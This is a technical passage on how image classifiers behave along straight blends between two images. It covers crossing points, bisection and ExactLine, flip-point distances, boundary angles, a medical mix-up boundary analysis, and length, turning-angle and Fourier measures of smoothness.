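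When there are many classes, every class can have a low probability partway along the line simply because the total is split among so many. Suppose the source and target classes have logits 10 − 10α and 10α, and 998 other classes stay at zero. At the source image, the source class has a probability of 0.96. At the midpoint, the source and target classes have only 0.11 each, still far more than any other class, and the remaining 0.77 is spread over the other 998. A dip in the middle of an ImageNet curve may be due only to this effect.

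Balasubramanian and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of images and altered one image in each pair almost invisibly, so that a ResNet-50 gave it the other image's label. The model then had high confidence in the same class at both ends of the path. In between, the median confidence in that class fell sharply to nearly zero, and individual curves often had abrupt, irregular drops. Logits that change linearly along the path cannot make a class's probability fall and then recover, so these logits must be nonlinear. The altered images are again a special case. The curve for one class also doesn't show whether the lost probability went mostly to one other class or was spread over hundreds.

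Ordinary networks usually seem to classify blends confidently, whichever class they choose. *RegMixup* (2022) measured the entropy of the output on blends, which is low when the probability is concentrated on few classes. A network with standard training had low entropy at every point between the two images, while one trained with mixup, the method of Zhang and colleagues, had higher entropy at almost every point. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) likewise found that mixup-trained networks become less certain as the mix approaches half and half, and linked this to their better calibration.

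That gradual curve comes from the training target and shouldn't be read as general caution about strange pictures. Mixup trains the classifier to give a source probability of 1 − α on a blend of two classes, which crosses at 0.5 and has a transition width of 0.8. This target isn't a straight line in the logits, because it requires a margin of ln((1 − α)/α), which is close to straight in the middle but grows in size without limit towards each end. *Position* (2026) proposes plotting logits against the mix and takes rough linearity as the signature of mixup in large models. That test seems reasonable in the middle of the path but poor near the photographs. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) looks at predictions instead, giving a fixed classifier blends drawn evenly from all mixes to see how ambiguity affects their linearity. Papers that describe linear behaviour between images can mean either logits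 or predictions, so anyone comparing them has to specify which.

A third class that wins with high confidence between the two photographs is the hardest case to interpret. Zhang and colleagues counted misses without distinguishing a label with a probability of 0.41 from one with 0.99. Even high confidence does not prove unusual behaviour, because large logits can produce it while changing linearly. A better check is to draw a straight line between the third class's logits at the two photographs and see whether its actual logit rises above that line. If "frog" has a logit of 6 at both ends and 6 in the middle, it won only because the other classes' logits fell below 6. If it has 1 at both ends and 9 in the middle, something in the blend itself, such as a texture or outline that neither photograph contains, has raised the logit for "frog".

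### Averaging many curves

Studies with thousands of paths usually report an average curve, which can look smooth even if none of the individual curves is. Suppose every source probability drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, at a different α on each path. The mean at any α is the fraction of paths that have not yet dropped. If the drop points follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.15, the mean curve falls from 0.9 to 0.1 between α = 0.308 and 0.692. Its width is 0.384, close to the 0.366 of the worked example, although every individual width is zero.

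The same problem arises whenever people average curves that change at different places. Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre (2026), in *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models*, studied virus levels in 46 people starting HIV treatment. Levels fell quickly and then flattened, and the estimated time of the change ranged from 0.25 to 2.45 months. The average trajectory bent more gradually than the curve for a typical patient. Their model estimates the timing and abruptness of each person's change separately, because variation in either can smooth the average. For image paths, the counterparts are the spread of the crossing points and the typical transition width, and a study should report both.

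The standard deviation at each α can hint at whether the individual curves are steps or smooth. Where the mean source probability is 0.5, step curves have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible, while identical smooth curves have a standard deviation of 0. *Infinite Class Mixup* (2023) plots both the mean and the standard deviation of the difference in class confidence, over 99,000 blends of CIFAR-100 test images. The median of many step curves is itself a step, so a median curve, like the one from Balasubramanian and colleagues, keeps the abruptness but doesn't show how widely the steps are scattered.

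Aligning the curves before averaging them is a more direct solution. The tester subtracts each path's crossing point from its α values, so that every curve crosses at zero. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, demonstrated the effect of alignment with 50 simulated learners. Each learner jumped from near chance to near-perfect accuracy in a single block of trials, at block 50 on average with a standard deviation of 32. The plain average rose gradually, unlike any individual learner's curve. When Smith and Ell aligned the learners at the block where each began a long run above 83% correct, the average showed the jump.

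Smith and Ell also warn that alignment can exaggerate a jump. By definition, the block just before the run cannot contain a high score, and the first blocks of the run cannot contain low ones. A classifier in evaluation mode has no random variation between trials, but a similar bias appears on paths with several crossings. If the tester aligns these paths by setting the first crossing to zero, the source class always leads before zero but may lead again after it. This rule alone makes the average look steadier on the left than on the right. The tester can avoid the problem by averaging only the single-crossing paths and reporting how many others there were. Fewer curves also contribute to the average farther from zero, since a path that crosses at α = 0.8 extends only 0.2 beyond the crossing.

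The curves should be shifted, not stretched. *A functional analysis of speed profiles* (2013) warped the distance axis to align chosen landmarks in the speed records of 36 vehicles that had stopped at a red light in slightly different places. This gave a representative profile, which the plain average had not. But warping α on an image path would lengthen some transitions and shorten others, changing the width that the tester wants to measure.

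Measuring each path before averaging avoids the need to align the paths. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did this for their main results, computing the share of rapid variation on each path and then averaging those shares. But their plots of output change against α average the curves themselves, in bands of α, so the smooth lines in those plots don't show that individual paths are smooth. For transition widths, a sensible summary is the median over paths, together with the number of paths that have no width because the source probability never reaches 0.9 or never falls to 0.1.

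## Finding where the predicted class changes

Testing a path in 100 equal steps locates each crossing point only to within a hundredth of the path. Bisection narrows that interval with a few more runs of the classifier. It uses only the predicted label of each blend, so it also works when the classifier's logits are not available.

### Bisection

Take a path whose two ends get different labels. Set a = 0, where the classifier predicts the source class, and b = 1, where it doesn't. Then:

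1. Run the classifier on the blend at the midpoint, m = (a + b)/2.
2. If it predicts the source class, replace a with m. Otherwise, replace b with m.
3. Repeat until a and b are close enough, and report the point halfway between them.

Each halving keeps a blend a that is predicted as the source class and a blend b that is predicted as another class, so the predicted class must change somewhere between them. After n halvings on a path of length L, a and b are L/2^n apart. For L = 20 and n = 20, this distance is about 0.00002, and the reported point is at most half that distance from a point where the class changes. A grid with that spacing would need about a million blends.

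Going much beyond 20 halvings is of little use, because 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. After 20 halvings, a pixel value that differs by 0.3 between the two photographs differs by only about 0.0000003 between a and b. Two or three more halvings reduce that difference to about the size of the rounding error.

Bisection finds one crossing and doesn't show whether there are others. Suppose the classifier predicts the source class from α = 0 to 0.2, the target class from 0.2 to 0.3, the source class again from 0.3 to 0.8, and the target class after that. The first midpoint, 0.5, has the source label, so the search moves to the right half and ends at 0.8. It never tests the left half, so it misses the crossings at 0.2 and 0.3. A tester could then mistake 0.8 for the first crossing, which is actually at 0.2.

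The rule above treats every label other than the source alike, so it finds a point where the prediction changes from the source to another class, which may be a third class rather than the target. In the earlier example with logits of 10 − 10α, 10α and a constant 6, it converges on 0.4, where the prediction changes to the third class. Bisecting on the sign of the margin would instead converge on 0.5, which is in the middle of the interval where the third class is predicted, so the label doesn't change there.

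Papers disagree on whether the decision boundary between two classes includes a point where their probabilities are equal but an arbitrarily small change to the input cannot switch the prediction from one to the other. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the boundary as every point where the classifier gives the two classes equal probabilities, which would include it. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) requires that an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction, which would exclude it. Only the second definition matches a crossing point.

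Karimi and colleagues avoided the problem with a stricter search, which reports a failure as soon as a midpoint gets a third label and otherwise continues until the two probabilities differ by less than 0.0001. They tried it on randomly paired training images from one pair of classes per dataset. On MNIST (the digits 1 and 2), it succeeded for 79% of pairs with a small convolutional network and 48% with a fully connected one. On Fashion-MNIST (trousers and pullovers), it succeeded for between 16% and 31% of pairs. On CIFAR-10 (cars and birds), it succeeded for 12% with a ResNet and 14% with a GoogLeNet.

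Each of these failures means that the network gave some blend on the path a third label, so at least 86% of the car-to-bird paths passed through a third class in both CIFAR-10 networks. This result covers only one pair of classes, and the two networks had test accuracies of 83% and 85%, which is low for CIFAR-10. Still, it suggests that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's finding for a two-class network, that most lines crossed the boundary once, may not carry over to ordinary classifiers with ten classes. Karimi and colleagues make much the same criticism of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's approach.

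The DeepDIG method shortens the path between two images before bisecting it. An autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) turns a source image into a similar image that the classifier assigns to the target class. A second autoencoder turns that result into a similar image that the classifier assigns to the source class. Training penalises each autoencoder for changing the image and for failing to get the wanted label. The two outputs lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary, so there is less room for a third class between them. Bisection then succeeded for 99% of pairs on MNIST and 71% to 74% on CIFAR-10.

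DeepDIG's images also look more natural. For trousers and pullovers, bisecting between random photographs gave pictures containing both garments, while DeepDIG's pictures looked like one or the other, although its CIFAR-10 images lost their colours. Unlike bisection, DeepDIG doesn't test the path between two chosen photographs, so it is useful for finding examples near a particular boundary but not for finding out what happens between two particular images.

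### Combining bisection with a grid

To reduce the risk of missing crossings, the tester can first classify a grid of blends and then bisect between each pair of neighbours with different labels. On a path of length 20 with 100 steps, neighbours are 0.2 apart, and 13 halvings reduce this to about 0.00002. After each search, the tester should compare the label at b with the label at the right-hand grid point. If the left grid point is "cat", the right one is "dog" and the search ends with "frog" at b, the same step contains at least one more crossing, which a second search between b and the right grid point will find.

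A grid still misses any stretch of another class that begins and ends between two neighbouring blends with the same label. If a stretch of width w falls at random relative to a grid with spacing h, and w is smaller than h, the chance of missing it is 1 − w/h. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 would miss a stretch 0.004 wide 60% of the time. Halving the spacing reduces this to 20%, and halving it again guarantees that at least one blend falls inside the stretch. But the tester does not know in advance how narrow the narrowest stretch is.

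Sampling missed a change of class in a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, varied the distance to an oncoming aircraft along a line. At every sampled point on one part of the line, the network advised turning weakly left, but an exact calculation found a stretch between those points where it advised turning strongly left. Although the inputs were a few numbers describing the other aircraft's position, sampling can miss a change between images in the same way.

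A bound on how fast the output changes can rule out hidden crossings. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest using the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible change in output per unit of distance, to choose the step size. The same idea can be used to check a single step. Suppose the leading class is ahead of another class by m₁ at one blend and m₂ at the next, a distance h away, and this lead can change by at most K per unit of distance. If m₁ + m₂ is greater than Kh, the lead cannot reach zero in between. For example, with leads of 8 and 7, K = 50 and h = 0.2, the sum is 15 and Kh is 10, so the lead stays above zero. If the inequality holds for every other class, the label cannot change within the step.

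A useful K is hard to find. The standard bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If each of 12 layers can stretch by a factor of 3, the bound is 531,441, even if no actual image is stretched by nearly that much. A bound that large would require impractically small steps.

### ExactLine: computing every crossing

The tester can avoid sampling if the network is piecewise linear, like the ReLU networks described earlier. Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine algorithm finds where each straight segment of the logits begins and ends. The tester can then calculate every crossing with simple algebra.

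The algorithm goes through the network one layer at a time. A linear or affine layer maps a straight segment to another straight segment, so it adds no bends. A ReLU layer bends the output only where one of the values entering it changes sign. If that value is q at the start of the segment and r at the end, it equals q + α(r − q) in between and reaches zero at

α = −q / (r − q).

ExactLine calculates this value for every unit in the layer, keeps the values between 0 and 1, and sorts them to get the new breakpoints. The network's output up to this layer is affine between neighbouring breakpoints, so each piece enters the next layer as a straight segment and the process repeats. Affine maps preserve ratios along a line, so a point a third of the way along a segment is still a third of the way along after the mapping. The algorithm uses this property to convert a breakpoint found in a later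 layer back to a position on the image path.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a person's age and income in thousands of dollars. It computes two sums, −1.7 × age + income + 3 and 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3, and applies a ReLU to each. The path runs from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000. The first sum rises from −1 to 2 and reaches zero at α = 1/3, while the second falls from 4 to −2 and reaches zero at 2/3. There are therefore three segments, and the outputs at their ends are:

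| α | First output | Second output | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

In the original example, the outputs are a loan-approval score and a premium. If they were the logits of two classes, the predicted class would change in the middle segment, where the difference between them falls from 2 to −1. The difference reaches zero two thirds of the way through that segment, at α = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3) = 0.556. The straight-line formula gives 4/(4 + 2) = 0.667 instead, because it uses only the two ends of the path and misses the bends.

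With more than two classes, only segments whose ends have different labels need further work. If the same class leads at both ends of a segment, its lead over each other class changes linearly and is positive at both ends, so it stays positive throughout. If the end labels differ, the tester calculates where each other class would overtake the current leader, moves to the earliest of these points, and repeats from there. This finds every class predicted along the segment, however short its stretch.

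ExactLine uses the same procedure for max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each small window of their input. It also handles fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLU, batch normalisation in evaluation mode, and any other layer that is affine within each of a finite number of flat-sided regions. Softmax at the output is not piecewise linear, but the tester can stop at the logits, which already determine the label. The method does not apply to networks with smooth activations inside them, such as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's, or to standard vision transformers, whose attention layers use softmax and multiply signals together. For these networks, a grid with bisection is the practical choice.

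In the worst case, a ReLU layer with d units breaks every incoming segment into d + 1 pieces, so the number of segments after l layers can grow roughly as d^l. In practice, most units keep the same sign along the whole line and add no breakpoints. On lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images, Sotoudeh and Thakur found averages of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 segments in three convolutional networks. The algorithm often ran in seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but large ImageNet networks took over an hour, mostly because of their very large max-pooling layers. These timings are from 2019, on CPUs rather than GPUs. Storing a large network's signals at thousands of breakpoints could need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, in which case the software splits the line and processes the parts separately. Rounding can also shift the breakpoints slightly, so the results are not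 perfectly exact.

Later work extends this reasoning to other networks and to larger parts of input space. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) considers units that jump from one constant value to another. Along a segment between two inputs, such a network's output is piecewise constant, and the number of pieces is at most the product of (p + 1) over the layers, where p is the number of units in a layer. *AffineLens* (2026) lists the affine regions throughout a flat-sided volume of input space. It finds one region by solving a linear program, then moves across its faces to the neighbouring regions. ExactLine is fast because it only handles a line, which is enough to find the crossings between two photographs.

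### The crossing on this path and the nearest boundary point

The distance from the source image to the boundary along this path is the crossing point multiplied by the path length. If the first crossing is at α = 0.4 on a path of length 20, the distance is 8. The smallest change that alters the prediction may be much smaller than this distance, because it may be in another direction.

In a companion paper, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, set out the problem of finding the smallest change. For an image x that the classifier assigns to class i, the closest flip point to class j is the point x̂ that minimises

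‖x̂ − x‖

subject to z_i(x̂) = z_j(x̂) and z_i(x̂) ≥ z_k(x̂) for every other class k. Together, the two conditions make x̂ a flip point. For images, one can also require every pixel value to stay within the displayable range. A ten-class classifier gives each image nine closest flip points, one for each of the other classes.

A crossing point on a straight path meets all of these conditions, so it is one of the candidates for the closest flip point. The distance to it along the path is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the closest flip point, but the path doesn't show how loose this bound is. The bound applies only to the two classes that meet at the crossing point. If the prediction changes from "cat" to "frog" at a distance of 8, the closest cat–frog flip point is at most 8 away, but the closest cat–dog flip point could be farther.

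The optimisation problem is non-convex, so a search can settle on a point that is closer than those around it but not the closest overall. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary started from the image itself and compared several optimisation programs on their ship-and-plane network. The programs almost always reached the same point, and some found a closer one for fewer than 5% of images. This is reassuring for a network with only 200 inputs but is weaker evidence about larger ones. The distance to a computed "closest" flip point is also an upper bound, though usually a far tighter one than the distance to a crossing on the line to another photograph.

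They also tested two shortcuts. One divides the score difference at the image by the length of its gradient, as if the boundary were flat and the output changed at a constant rate. This underestimated the true distance by a factor of 20 or more for some images. The other uses the gradient only to choose a direction, then searches along it until the prediction changes. The distances found this way averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point, although for 7% of the images the line left the range of valid pixel values before reaching a boundary. So a straight-line search can estimate the nearest distance well if it follows the gradient, but there is no reason to expect a path towards another photograph to do so.

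Bisection can also improve on the output of an adversarial attack, which looks for a small change that makes the classifier give the wrong label. For one image, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran an attack limited to a change of 0.5. It returned an image 0.494 away, while the closest flip point was 0.178 away. The line from the original to the attacked image crossed the boundary well before its end, so searching that line would have given a better estimate of the distance to the boundary with very little computation.

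The nearest distance can help identify errors. On the datasets in Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's flip-point paper, misclassified inputs, even those with high softmax scores, tended to be much closer to a flip point than correctly classified ones. There is no good reason to expect distances towards arbitrary target photographs to separate right from wrong answers equally well.

### The angle of crossing

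Part of the gap between the two distances comes from the angle at which the path meets the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is a distance h from the source image. If the path makes an angle θ with the boundary surface, it travels

h / sin θ

before crossing. At 90 degrees, the path goes straight to the nearest point and the two distances are equal. At 30 degrees the path distance is twice as long, at 10 degrees it is 5.8 times as long, and at 5 degrees it is 11.5 times as long. A crossing at a distance of 8 and an angle of 10 degrees would put the nearest boundary point only 1.4 away. Real boundaries curve, so the formula is only a rough guide, and the boundary may come closer still somewhere else.

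Measuring the angle requires the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it at the crossing. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) estimated the normal from many nearby boundary points. They first used bisection to find a crossing as precisely as the computer's arithmetic allowed, then drew 5,000 random points around it with a standard deviation of 0.000001. They ran an adversarial attack from each point to reach the other side of the boundary, and bisected between the start and end points. This gave 5,000 points on a tiny patch of the boundary. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of points is most and least spread out. On a nearly flat patch, the points spread out in every direction except the perpendicular one, so the direction of least spread approximates the normal.

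Bell and colleagues found that lines between test images tend to cross the boundary obliquely. Lines from test images to adversarial versions of them also crossed at an angle, but closer to the perpendicular. This fits the geometry, because the shortest path to a boundary is perpendicular to it, and adversarial attacks search for a short path across. Bell and colleagues suggest that the obliqueness may help explain why classifiers are vulnerable to these attacks.

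Oblique crossings are only weak evidence of a defect in the network, because a line that isn't aimed at the boundary will usually cross it obliquely. In a space with many dimensions, almost any direction is nearly parallel to a given flat surface. A random direction among the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit would typically meet a flat boundary at less than two degrees, whatever the classifier. Comparing the angles for two classifiers on the same image pairs would be more informative.

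When the logits are available, the normal at a crossing between classes s and t can be computed with one backward pass through the network. It is the gradient of the margin, z_s − z_t, with respect to the pixels, wherever that gradient exists and isn't zero. The sampling method takes more computation because it needs at least d − 1 independent nearby points, where d is the number of dimensions in the image. This is feasible for MNIST but would mean more than 150,000 points for a typical ImageNet input. The tester has to use the gradient of the margin and not of the training loss, which also depends on the other classes. Bell and colleagues found that the training gradients were not perpendicular to the boundary, and they attribute this to the presence of more than two classes.

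The angle θ also affects the transition width. The margin changes along the path at a rate of L × g × sin θ per unit of α, where L is the path length and g is the length of the margin's gradient. If there are two classes and this rate is constant, the transition width is 4.394 divided by the rate. A path that crosses at 10 degrees then has a transition almost six times as wide as a perpendicular path of the same length, so the label can change gradually even when the boundary is sharp.

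Blazek and Lin (2020), in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning*, give a direct example of path distance not matching robustness. They proposed a way to build networks from linear separators between groups of similar training images, and compared them with networks of the same size trained by gradient descent. For each test image that both networks classified correctly, they chose 20 targets and blended the image towards each one until the label changed. The targets were either test images from other classes or white noise made of random black and white pixels. They measured distance as the average change per pixel.

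The two kinds of network changed label at about the same distance along paths towards other images. The new networks kept the original label further along paths towards white noise, and were also several times more resistant to adversarial attacks designed against them. Paths between real images therefore did not show a large difference in robustness that the other two tests detected.

However, distances to noise cannot be compared with distances to other digits. If each noise pixel is equally likely to be black or white, its expected difference from any pixel value between 0 and 1 is exactly 0.5, so a crossing at α = 0.4 always means an average change of about 0.2 per pixel. Two digits share a mostly black background and differ far less, so the same crossing point means a smaller change. Blazek and Lin avoided this problem by comparing the networks on one kind of target at a time. The smallest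 of the 20 distances would estimate the distance to the nearest boundary better than their average, because each one is an upper bound on that distance.

### Boundary analysis of medical classifiers

Crossing points from many paths can also show whether a classifier leans towards one class. Byfield, Poulett and colleagues proposed this check for medical image classifiers in *MEDISURE* (2024) and called it mix-up boundary analysis. It needs only predicted labels, so an outside assessor can use it without the model's weights or confidence scores.

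Their main test used brain scans, 17 without a tumour and 21 with one. They paired every scan in the first group with every scan in the second, giving 357 paths. They divided each path into 60 equal parts and made one blend at a random point in each part. Whenever the predicted class changed between neighbouring blends, they recorded the α halfway between them. One histogram shows these crossing points, and another shows where the predicted class differed from the class of the scan that made up most of the blend. On a path with a single crossing, bisection would reach about the same precision with six runs of the classifier instead of 60, but the denser sampling also detects repeated crossings.

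Byfield and colleagues expect a fair and robust classifier to have crossings centred on 0.5. For their classifier with 97% accuracy, most crossings were slightly to the left of 0.5. Blends on that side were mostly tumour-free, so they concluded that the model was slightly biased towards predicting a tumour when there was none. A classifier with 71% accuracy had a mean crossing near 0.3, which they interpreted as a bias towards "no tumour". These interpretations conflict. If the left side is mostly tumour-free in both plots, a crossing at 0.3 means that the model predicts a tumour even in blends that are 60% or more tumour-free, which is a stronger bias towards "tumour".

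Another problem with the weaker model's histogram is that the analysis included misclassified scans. An accuracy of 71% corresponds to 27 correct answers out of 38. If those are the same 38 scans, the model classified both ends correctly on at most 182 of the 357 paths, however the 11 errors were divided between the groups. On many of the other paths, the predicted label was the same at both ends, so there may have been no crossing, or two or more. The histogram mixes a shift in the boundary with ordinary errors on unblended scans. Separating the paths by whether both ends were correct would show how much of the shift remains. The 357 paths also share only 38 scans, so they are not independent.

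Byfield and colleagues also tested a breast cancer classifier with three classes and an accuracy of 80%, comparing two classes at a time. Here the histograms had spikes where blends were between 80% and 100% "normal". They suggest that some images wrongly labelled "normal" needed only a little of another image before the prediction changed. The method could plausibly be used to find individual images whose labels change easily, so that a clinician could review them.

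The case for 0.5 as the ideal is weaker. A crossing can be early or late because one photograph has a larger margin than the other, as the straight-line formula shows. Even when the histogram is centred on 0.5, the boundary may lie very close to every scan in some other direction. In tumour screening, a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a hospital may want the classifier to report a tumour before the tumour scan makes up half of the blend.

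## Measuring length and smoothness along the path

Researchers use measures of length and smoothness to describe how much the classifier's output moves back and forth along the path, which the crossing point and transition width don't show. They use the word "length" for three separate quantities.

### Three different lengths

The pixel distance covered by a class is the part of the path that the classifier assigns to it:

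D_k = ‖x_t − x_s‖ × (total range of α over which the predicted class is k).

Suppose a path has length 20 and the prediction is "cat" until α = 0.4, "frog" until 0.6 and "dog" after that. Cat then covers a distance of 8, frog 4 and dog 8. These distances always add up to the path length, but they don't show whether a class covers one stretch or several, so the tester should also report the number of stretches.

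The output length is the total distance that the classifier's output travels:

output length = Σ_i ‖y(α_{i+1}) − y(α_i)‖.

Here y can be a single probability, the whole list of probabilities, or the logits. When y is a single number, the output length is also called the total variation.

The third quantity is the length of the curve that the path traces inside the network. If h_ℓ(x) is the list of values that layer ℓ produces for a picture x, this length is

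Σ_i ‖h_ℓ(x(α_{i+1})) − h_ℓ(x(α_i))‖.

Adding blends between the existing ones can increase the last two sums but never reduce them, because going through an intermediate point is never shorter than going directly. A coarse grid can therefore underestimate both. In a ReLU network, the logits and hidden values change linearly between the breakpoints that ExactLine finds, so adding up the distances between their values at consecutive breakpoints gives the exact lengths of their paths.

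### What the output length measures

Suppose the source probability is 0.98, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.02 at four successive blends. It changes by 0.78, 0.50 and 0.68, which add up to an output length of 1.96. The net change is 0.96, so the excess is 1.00. This is twice the 0.50 rise in the middle, because the probability has to fall by another 0.50 to undo that rise.

The excess is zero if the probability never rises. A steady decline from 0.98 to 0.02 and a sudden drop between the same values both have an output length of 0.96. So for one probability, reversals increase the output length, but the abruptness of the change, which the transition width already measures, does not affect it.

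The length computed from all the class probabilities also includes detours through other classes. A direct path from certainty about "cat" to certainty about "dog" has a length of √2, or about 1.41. A path that goes through certainty about "frog" has a length of about 2.83, even if the cat probability never rises and the dog probability never falls.

Logits avoid the flattening that softmax causes, but doubling every logit also doubles the length of the curve. Dividing the length by the net change removes this effect. In the example above, the ratio is 1.96 / 0.96 = 2.04, while a curve without reversals would score 1. The ratio is unstable when the net change is close to zero, as it often is on within-class paths. The excess is the better number to report in those cases.

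Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, averaged the output length over many straight paths between training images to measure how complex a network's function is. They found that this average correlated closely with a Fourier-based measure and was easier to program. Their image experiments used small fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets.

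One comparison gave networks the same images but two different tasks: classifying each image, or predicting its class number directly, such as the value of a digit. Networks with longer output paths predicted numbers more accurately, but path length had no clear relationship with classification accuracy. A long output path is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. The average also combines within-class and between-class paths, which could hide a difference between them. With ten equally common classes, about nine in ten random pairs are between-class.

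### Trajectory length in random and trained networks

Raghu and colleagues used the name "trajectory length" for the length of the curve in a hidden layer, and wrote it as an integral:

l = ∫ ‖dz(t)/dt‖ dt,

where z(t) is the layer's output at position t. The sum given earlier approximates this integral. They studied how the length changes with depth in fully connected networks with random weights. Each layer multiplies the size of a small step along the curve by some factor, and these factors compound. A typical factor of 1.4 would make the curve about 29 times longer after ten layers, while a factor of 0.7 would shrink it to about 3% of its original length.

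Their theorem gives a lower bound on the expected length. For wide ReLU layers, the published bound is multiplied by about σ_w at each layer, where σ_w²/k is the variance of the weights in layers of k units. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that a 2 was missing from the formula, and the original researchers confirmed this. With the 2 restored, the factor is about σ_w/2. The usual starting weights for ReLU networks have σ_w = √2, so the correction lowers the factor from 1.41 to 0.71. With these weights, the bound shrinks with depth and no longer shows that the curve gets longer.

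Hanin and colleagues then calculated the expected length itself. For a network with these starting weights, n_0 inputs, n_L outputs and hidden layers of widths n_1 to n_{L−1}, the ratio of output length to input length averages about

C √(n_L/n_0) exp(−(5/8) Σ_ℓ 1/n_ℓ),

where C is close to 1. With ten hidden layers of 100 units, the exponential is 0.94, so depth makes the curve slightly shorter. Exponential growth still occurs if the weights are larger. Multiplying all weights and biases by 1.5 in a network with ten layers of weights makes the output about 58 times longer.

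The two papers also used different curves. Raghu and colleagues summarise their theorem's condition on the path as "not a line", but the condition as written rules out only lines through the origin, and a line between two photographs would almost never pass through it. Their experiments followed circular arcs, cos(πt/2)x_s + sin(πt/2)x_t. Halfway along, an arc gives each image a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5, so it doesn't lose contrast as a straight blend does. Hanin and colleagues tested straight segments in small random networks, and the average lengths closely matched their formula.

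Neither result settles what happens in a trained classifier. Hanin and colleagues state that theirs may not hold after training, and experiments by Raghu and colleagues suggest that training can considerably change how length grows with depth. They followed an arc between two CIFAR-10 images through a convolutional network that started with the usual weights. Before training, the curve's length did not grow exponentially with depth. Training made the weights larger, which caused exponential growth except at the pooling layers and the last fully connected layer. In a second network, which used batch normalisation, the normalising layers shortened the curve.

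A longer curve in a hidden layer doesn't necessarily mean a more complicated function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged but makes the curve in that hidden layer ten times longer. Raw hidden lengths are therefore a poor way to compare networks. Dividing the length by the straight-line distance between the curve's ends removes the effect of scale. This ratio is 1 for a straight line and 1.57 for a semicircle.

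### How the path bends in the last hidden layer

Most classifiers compute their logits from the last hidden layer with a single linear step, so each class has a convex region in the space of that layer's values, usually called the feature space. The same is true in pixel space for a linear classifier. The predicted label can therefore change from cat to dog and back to cat only if the curve in feature space bends or doubles back. However, a curve can bend a great deal without leaving one class's region.

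Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, plotted two such curves for a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, whose last hidden layer has 64 values. The first came from a straight pixel path between two images that the network labels "cat", and it was far from straight in the feature space. The second path ran from a photograph of a bird among parallel wires to a copy with the wires edited out. Its ends were about twice as far apart in the feature space as the two cats, but the curve bent less. The paper shows both curves as flat projections and does not measure how much they bend, so these two examples show that strong bending can happen but not how common it is.

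Measuring the angle between successive steps gives such a number. If d_n is the change in the hidden layer at step n, the turning angle is

θ_n = arccos( d_n · d_{n+1} / (‖d_n‖ ‖d_{n+1}‖) ).

The turning angle is 0 degrees if the curve continues straight ahead and 180 degrees if it reverses. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) measured this angle for two convolutional ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The curve stayed fairly straight in the convolutional networks, but in the transformers it often turned sharply during the first few steps and then straightened out.

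Kim and colleagues started each path at one image and moved every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the model's training loss, rather than moving toward a second photograph. Over 50 steps, each value changed by a total of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two photographs with a root-mean-square difference of 0.3 are six times as far apart as the ends of such a path. The same pattern held for many other gradient directions, and mostly disappeared when they first added random noise to the image. If it extends to image blends, a transformer's curve should turn most near the two photographs and less in the middle, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

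The type of architecture does not fully explain the difference either. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with two components typical of transformers (smooth GELU activations and layer normalisation), behaved like the transformers. A small transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network behaved more like the convolutional networks. Comparisons between models should therefore report activations, normalisation and training method as well as the type of architecture.

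Turning angles depend on the step size. On a smooth curve, each angle shrinks as the steps get smaller, but rounding error can produce large false angles when the steps are very small. It is safer to compare the total turning along the path and to check that it changes little when the number of steps doubles.

*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2023) measures the same angle along sequences of video frames, for many architectures and training methods. It compares how much the video's path turns in a network's output representation with how much it turns in pixel space, to test whether the network straightens it. A straight blend doesn't turn in pixel space, so a network can only keep it straight or bend it. Results about straightening natural videos therefore can't show which networks bend image blends least.

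### The Fourier measure

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured smoothness by splitting each probability curve into waves. The discrete Fourier transform represents a sampled curve as a sum of waves with different frequencies. For class k, the strength of the wave with frequency f is the magnitude of

P_k(f) = Σ_t p_k(α_t) exp(−2πi f t),

where t counts the images along the path and f is in cycles per image. They averaged the magnitudes over all classes to get A(f), and calculated the share above a threshold:

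high-frequency fraction = Σ_{f > 0.05} A(f) / Σ_f A(f).

A frequency of 0.05 means one cycle every 20 images. On a path of 70 images, waves with four or more cycles count as high-frequency. Neighbouring images were a fixed distance apart, so the threshold corresponds to the same pixel distance on every path within a dataset.

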